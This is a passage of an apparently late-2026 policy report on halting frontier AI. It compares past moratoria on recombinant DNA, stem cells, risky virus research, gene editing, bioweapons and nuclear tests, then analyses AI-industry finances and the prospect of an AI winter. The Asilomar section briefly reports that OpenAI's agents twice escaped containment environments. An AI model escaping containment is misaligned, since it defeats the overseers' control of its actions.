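| Stem cells, 2001–09 | The US government, as a funder | Federal money for work on new embryonic cell lines | Conditions on grants | An order by President Obama | US research 35–40% below the expected level, mostly in the early years |
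| Risky virus experiments, 2014–17 | The US government, as a funder | New grants to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Review of grants | Case-by-case approval | Delays to about 20 projects |
| Heritable gene editing | Most scientists, and dozens of countries by law | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Ethics committees and medical regulators | Still in place, despite a breach in 2018 | Small so far |
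| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Countries that joined the treaty | Developing, making or storing the weapons | No routine inspections | Still in place, though the Soviet Union broke it | Small for countries with nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear tests, from the 1990s | Nearly all nuclear powers | All nuclear explosions | More than 300 monitoring stations | Still in place, under strain | Small for countries that had already tested a lot |

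### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with germs that cause disease. Nobody knew what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped.

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They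 asked for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but few laboratories had the technique, and several of the scientists calling for the halt were doing this research themselves.

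About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, from February 24 to 27, 1975, and replaced the halt with rules that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones required sealed rooms, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep postponing a few of the most dangerous experiments. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that these guidelines became the model for those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The NIH issued its rules in 1976 and relaxed them in later years as evidence of safety accumulated.

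The halt did little lasting harm to innovation. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists used bacteria to make human insulin.

Asilomar is the best precedent for a short pause that ends in strict regulation, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. But the biologists had two advantages that AI developers lack. They halted the work before anyone was selling products based on it, and they soon had precautions they could test, such as bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents have twice escaped from environments meant to contain them, and nobody knows how to weaken a highly capable model so that it is safe but still useful.

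### When a government stops paying

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any kind of cell in the body, but researchers obtain them by destroying human embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still create new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

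*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect by counting the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, it did the same for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the government had not restricted research on RNA interference.

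An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose that American papers building on the RNA interference work doubled, while those building on the stem cell work grew only 1.2 times, and that foreign papers grew equally fast in both fields. American stem cell research would then be

1 − 1.2/2 = 40 percent

below its expected level. The real shortfall was 35 to 40 percent. Most of it came between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered, led by scientists at elite universities and those working with foreign partners. Private money for the field seems to have roughly matched public money.

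The figure probably overstates the loss to science as a whole, because a project that moved abroad lowered the American count and raised the foreign count used for comparison. Citations are also an imperfect measure of research. But the recovery is strong evidence that scientists can get around a limit on one source of money. The field itself began that way. Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, so James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used a company's money to isolate the cells for the first time.

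The government used the same method in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later exempted roughly half of them, including work on mice for testing MERS treatments.

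In December 2017 the government replaced the 2014 pause with a review of each proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension. Neither the 2014 pause nor the review covered work funded privately or by other countries.

Both cases resemble past AI winters more than a ban, because the government only withdrew its funding. A worldwide ban would also cut off private money and foreign partners, which kept American stem cell research going.

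### Gene-edited babies

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all later generations. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries already prohibited starting such a pregnancy.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The safeguards against such editing had failed, and the public learned of it only after the girls were born. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

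The restraint held after this breach. Most scientists condemned the experiment, and not many others repeated it. AI Impacts lists human gene editing among the technologies that countries barely pursue, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

Few people need embryo editing, which helps the halt hold. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. But there may be more money in embryo editing than there used to be. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study it.

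A ban on superintelligence might fail after a single violation, while a ban on gene editing can survive an occasional one because each violation directly affects only a few children.

### Biological weapons and nuclear tests

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but provides no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it and, at about the same time, secretly expanded its own biological weapons program, which tens of thousands of people eventually worked on. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

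AEI used this case in 2023 to argue against pausing AI, since a rival might again ignore an agreement and race ahead. The case is a good argument against a treaty without inspections. It also gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret state project, because the Soviet program employed a huge number of people and stayed largely hidden for more than a decade.

Biological weapons work is hard to monitor because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use much of the same equipment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says military AI is probably harder to check, since software is intangible and changes quickly. Large training runs are easier to check than either because they need many chips.

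The first nuclear test ban, in 1963, covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. It left out underground tests, which shake the ground for thousands of miles but were harder to tell from earthquakes. The nuclear powers continued testing underground.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, most nuclear powers have observed it. India and Pakistan held short series of tests in 1998, and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017, as Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later*.

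Kalau (2026), in *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations*, reports that the nuclear test monitoring network has never missed a confirmed test. But a test that everyone missed would probably never be confirmed, so this record is weaker evidence than it seems. A country can muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the United States recently blew up a tunnel with ordinary explosives to learn how to detect such tests, which some people accuse China of conducting.

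International inspectors could settle some of these disputes, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. Until then, they can only practice, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that a shortage of money also threatens the monitoring.

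The testing moratorium also suits the countries that had already learned what they needed from testing. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests and could then rely on computer simulations. China and France insisted on a last round of tests before they would stop. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up.

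Even these incentives may not be enough to preserve the halt on nuclear testing. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both countries deny.

The countries that gave up nuclear testing had mostly finished the work that required it. No AI company or government is in that position, and a country that is behind would want to catch up before it stopped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier work, warns that rivals are unlikely to consider a proposal fair if it preserves one country's lead, citing the failed American plan of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control.

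### How AI compares

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) studies attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present. It finds that success depends most on how useful the weapon is. Clear rules, a small number of countries and a way to check compliance also help. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter very little. The table applies these conditions to a halt on frontier AI and adds two that helped in the cases above.

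| Condition | Where it helped | How a halt on frontier AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Nuclear tests, recombinant DNA | Fairly good. A few companies, mostly in two countries, train the largest models |
| Violations are easy to detect | Nuclear tests | Mixed. Large training runs are hard to hide, but research and small runs are not |
| A clear line | Nuclear tests, gene-edited pregnancies | Mixed. A limit on training compute is clear but goes out of date, and "superintelligence" is vague |
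| Little immediate profit or military value | Recombinant DNA, gene-edited babies | Poor |
| Good substitutes | Nuclear tests, gene-edited babies | Mixed. People could keep using existing models, but these would not give anyone the advantage of superintelligence |
| The ban can survive some cheating | Gene-edited babies | Poor, if one misaligned system could kill everyone |

The better scores depend on training runs being large, so they will get worse as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) says governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

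AI's commercial value will be harder to deal with. The biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 had no shareholders. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that governments owned nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies develop AI and already sell it worldwide.

Arms control is also somewhat encouraging. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans usually hold better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. But the United States and the Soviet Union also kept to several very complicated treaties, which had only two main parties and applied in peacetime. An agreement between the United States and China would have both advantages. Experience with inspections comes mostly from nuclear agreements, though. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts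 more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required verification, but only two major ones in the rest of postwar arms control.

### Is restraint common or rare?

People who support slowing AI say restraint is much more common than most people think. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (Maas, 2022) lists dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima was never built.

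Katja Grace of AI Impacts adds examples from medicine, where caution has sometimes held back very valuable technologies. US regulators prevented human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Critics reply that few of these technologies offered anything like the rewards of advanced AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) looks for precedents among inventions that transformed economies. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial methods to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and England repealed the bans. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose limits on AI because AI could greatly increase a country's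 power.

The English case is weaker evidence against a halt than it may seem, because England kept using the machines and only wanted to keep them from other countries. Those countries therefore had good reason to help the smugglers. A halt that also bound the country proposing it would give its rivals less reason to cheat, especially if they shared its fears.

Both sides have trouble counting cases, because the technologies that went ahead are well known, while an abandoned one may survive only as a memo in an archive. Suppose people proposed 30 dangerous technologies, built 10 and abandoned 20. If historians knew about all 10 that were built but only 5 of the others, they would find restraint in 5 of 15 cases, or a third, when the true share was two thirds. Maas argues that we therefore probably underestimate how often people hold back.

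But a list of abandoned technologies can also exaggerate restraint, because people abandon most projects for ordinary reasons. Maas includes DARPA's disappointing Strategic Computing Initiative and early electric cars. He suggests that drivers saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but poor batteries explain why electric cars were abandoned at least as well. Neither case shows that people will give up something that works and makes money. Maas acknowledges that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long wait before anything became profitable.

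Among the cases here, nuclear testing is the best example of powerful countries giving up something that worked, though they did so when they needed it least. The critics are therefore right that history offers no close precedent for a long halt on AI. But as advocates point out, this does not make a halt impossible, because a technology's value depends partly on what people believe about it. Grace argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, it is worth no more to them than a useless machine. She accepts that decision-makers might not believe this, or might care more about success now than about a disaster later.

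## Could a loss of investment bring another winter?

Investors could slow AI considerably without any law, as funders did before the earlier winters. In late 2026 AI share prices fell sharply and loans became harder to get, but the companies behind frontier models were still growing fast. They had also promised to spend far more than they earned, so they depended on investors and lenders who might withdraw their support.

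### The finances of late 2026

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed to 47 percent, after revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter.

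The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed short-term deals for computing power, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. Without share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made a profit.

The spending commitments are much larger, at $895.4 billion. At the third quarter's rate, that equals

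895.4 / (17 × 4) ≈ 13 years of revenue.

About $70 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If revenue stopped growing, those payments would take all of the company's revenue for the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected payments for computing.

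Anthropic would not run out of money quickly. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's level with no revenue. It can also get out of some deals. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter capefearadvisors, says either side can cancel the company's $1.25-billion-a-month contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. But the long contracts make sense only if customers keep buying much more each year.

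Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier. It forecasts about $130 billion for the next quarter (Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026)). That would be a 12 percent rise in total revenue, but the next quarter has an extra week (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). Revenue per week would rise about 4 percent, from 115.8/13 = $8.9 billion to 130/14 = $9.3 billion. Even so, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year to about 75 percent (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026)).

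Shares fell anyway. At the end of October, Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent in a day after growth in Google's search advertising slowed, partly because of its own AI answers, and Amazon reported a sharp drop in free cash flow (Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, leaving it 11.9 percent below its October record, according to the Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

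Chip shares did worse, falling more than 10 percent for a second straight month, which had not happened since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Their main index, the SOX, then recovered to 10,000 points but fell 6.4 percent the next day, December 4 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

Politics caused part of the November fall. Two days earlier, American voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that would curb data centers (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). In September, when the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown, the Nasdaq lost only 147 points, less than 1 percent (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). Investors seem to have feared limits on data center construction more than the executives' call for a slowdown,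 though the comparison is rough because higher interest rates had also made them nervous by November.

### From share prices to a training run

When one investor sells a share to another, the company's bank balance doesn't change. A market fall affects research mainly by changing how much the company and the businesses that build for it can borrow.

The weakest borrowers are the neoclouds, smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. As their shares fell, lenders worried more about being repaid. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record on November 5, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). CoreWeave is one of the largest neoclouds. Within days, some banks were reluctant to finance new AI deals even when companies like Google or Anthropic guaranteed them (Reuters, *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked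 by market selloff*, 2026). Nebius, another neocloud, had already dropped a plan to sell high-interest bonds.

Credit was tightening before the November fall. In September, CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, had to make big concessions to sell $2.3 billion of bonds, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. It sold them at 98.5 cents on the dollar and agreed to pay 7.875 percent interest. All four risky data center bonds that had gone on sale since July were offered at a discount, compared with three of the ten in the year before. The Information found that no major deal had collapsed by then.

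High borrowing costs stop construction when they use up the expected profit. For example, a developer might expect a data center to earn 12 percent of its cost each year. Borrowing at 8 percent would leave 4 percent as profit. Borrowing at 11 percent would leave only 1 percent, which a few months' delay in getting electricity could wipe out.

A developer who cancels a building also cancels the chips for it. Of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centers last quarter, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers. The other $47.5 billion came from neoclouds, industry and other businesses. Even if that whole second group halved its orders, Nvidia's data center revenue would fall by

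(47.5 / 2) / 107.6 ≈ 22 percent,

which would be painful, but would leave it well above the level of a year ago. Nvidia would also have a problem with its own suppliers, since its commitments to them have grown from $279 billion to $390 billion.

The last step is the slowest, because chips already in use keep working and a canceled data center affects training only from the date it would have opened. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the capacity the United States expects to add in 2028, Reuters reports. Until then, a crash might help a developer with plenty of cash. Neoclouds that lost customers would have to rent out their chips more cheaply, and the short-term computing that pushed Anthropic into a loss would cost less.

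Less computing power also buys less delay than one might expect, because methods keep improving. Suppose that a crash leaves a developer with half the compute it had planned for. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the developer gets there

log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63 years,

or nearly eight months, late. At a sixfold rate the delay is under five months. The real delay would be longer, since researchers would have less compute for the experiments that produce better methods.

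### How this differs from the earlier winters

In the 1970s a few officials could end a line of research by not renewing a grant. Today a few companies have similar power, but they compete with each other and have profitable businesses to pay for AI. Strategists at Morgan Stanley expect the four largest hyperscalers to keep to their spending plans, while weaker borrowers may have to cut back (EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026)). In response to the election, the analyst Dan Ives, whom Oreskovic quotes, moved his forecast for the peak in spending growth forward to 2027. He still expects the large technology companies to spend over $1 trillion that year.

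The hyperscalers fund part of this with debt. Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026, so they also need lenders to keep lending. Guarantees also tie companies together. The vehicle that owns some of the Google chips Anthropic uses has about $35 billion of debt, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to cover most of the loss. It might be able to, but a lender with guarantees from five companies in the same industry is less protected than it seems, because a downturn could hurt all five at once.

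The products are also much better. Companies that bought expert systems had to maintain the rules themselves, but the developers of Claude and ChatGPT maintain the models for their customers. Nobody could write a report like ALPAC's or Lighthill's about the models of 2026, which are improving faster than they were a year ago.

Investors can still lose money on a technology that works if companies build too much of it or competition drives down the price. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Most customers have also yet to see much return. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and the share had not risen. Some of the others may be using AI badly or passing the savings on to their own customers. But Anthropic has signed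 contracts on the assumption that businesses will spend far more on AI than they do now, and companies that see no effect on their profits have little reason to do so.

If another AI winter comes, it will most likely start with customers who believe that the models work but decide they are not worth the price. Lenders would then refuse to finance the next data center.

### Correction or winter?

The Nasdaq's fall of more than 10 percent is what traders call a correction. A winter, by the measure in *The prospect of an AI winter*, requires annual investment in AI to fall by at least half. The large technology companies planned to spend about $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and equipment, according to The Information. If that is a fair guide to annual investment, a winter would mean $350 billion a year or less. Even $350 billion would be far more than the whole field had before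 any earlier winter.

| Sign | In a correction | In a winter | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' spending | Grows more slowly | Falls by half or more | Still growing |
| Credit | Costs more, and weak borrowers fail | Strong companies cannot borrow either | Costs more; some banks hesitate even with strong guarantors |
| Nvidia's sales | Grow more slowly | Fall for several quarters | Still growing |
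| AI developers' revenue | Grows more slowly | Shrinks as customers cancel | Up 47 percent in a quarter at Anthropic |
| Frontier training | Some runs are smaller or later | Developers cannot pay for new runs | OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed runs, but for safety and security |

Of the indicators in the table, only credit has moved some way toward a winter. Share prices are a poor guide on their own, since chip shares had their worst two months in years while Nvidia's sales were doubling. For a winter, interest in the field would also have to fall, with fewer students choosing AI and researchers leaving for other work, and such a decline usually takes years to show.

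### Would a crash do the work of a halt?

A crash would lead to fewer new data centers, which many advocates of a halt want, but in other ways it would be a poor substitute for a halt.

A crash would make large training runs harder to afford but, unlike a halt, would not forbid them. A developer that had lost customers would have idle chips, and might use them to train a better model and win the customers back. Existing models would stay on sale, and researchers could go on improving them and the methods already published. Governments could continue their own projects, perhaps with chips bought cheaply from bankrupt companies. If American investors withdrew and China's government kept paying, the American lead would shrink without any agreement in return.

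Developers short of money might also cut safety work first, since alignment research, unlike serving customers, usually brings in no immediate revenue. Voluntary restraint would be harder too. Anthropic can afford to hold back new models while it improves its misuse filters, but a company that could not pay next month's computing bill would be under great pressure to release whatever it had. Independent safety groups could lose funding if they depended on donations from AI employees whose shares had lost their value. In a crash, binding rules would protect safety work better than goodwill, unless governments relaxed them to help the industry. They might, because AI construction accounts for much of US economic growth.

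A slowdown caused by a loss of investment would end when investors expected to make money again, whether or not anyone had learned to align a superintelligence. By then, better methods and cheap chips would be available, so progress could be sudden. If Benjamin Todd is right that people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists after a crash, governments would be less prepared for the recovery than they are now.

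Bankruptcies could also make a later halt harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a neocloud with 50,000 chips in one building fairly easily, but its creditors might sell those chips in small lots to hundreds of buyers. A government that wanted to keep the option of a halt would need to record those sales as they happened.

A deliberate halt would probably cause a crash too. If a law forbade Anthropic to train the models it was counting on to pay for its financial commitments, those commitments would still fall due, and lenders and chipmakers would share the losses. Shares fell by more than 5 percent in a day when new limits on construction merely became more likely. The legislators who drafted the current bills would have to decide who bears those debts, or the first bankruptcies could create strong pressure to lift the halt. If a crash came before the halt, that problem would be smaller,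 because investors would already have taken much of the loss.
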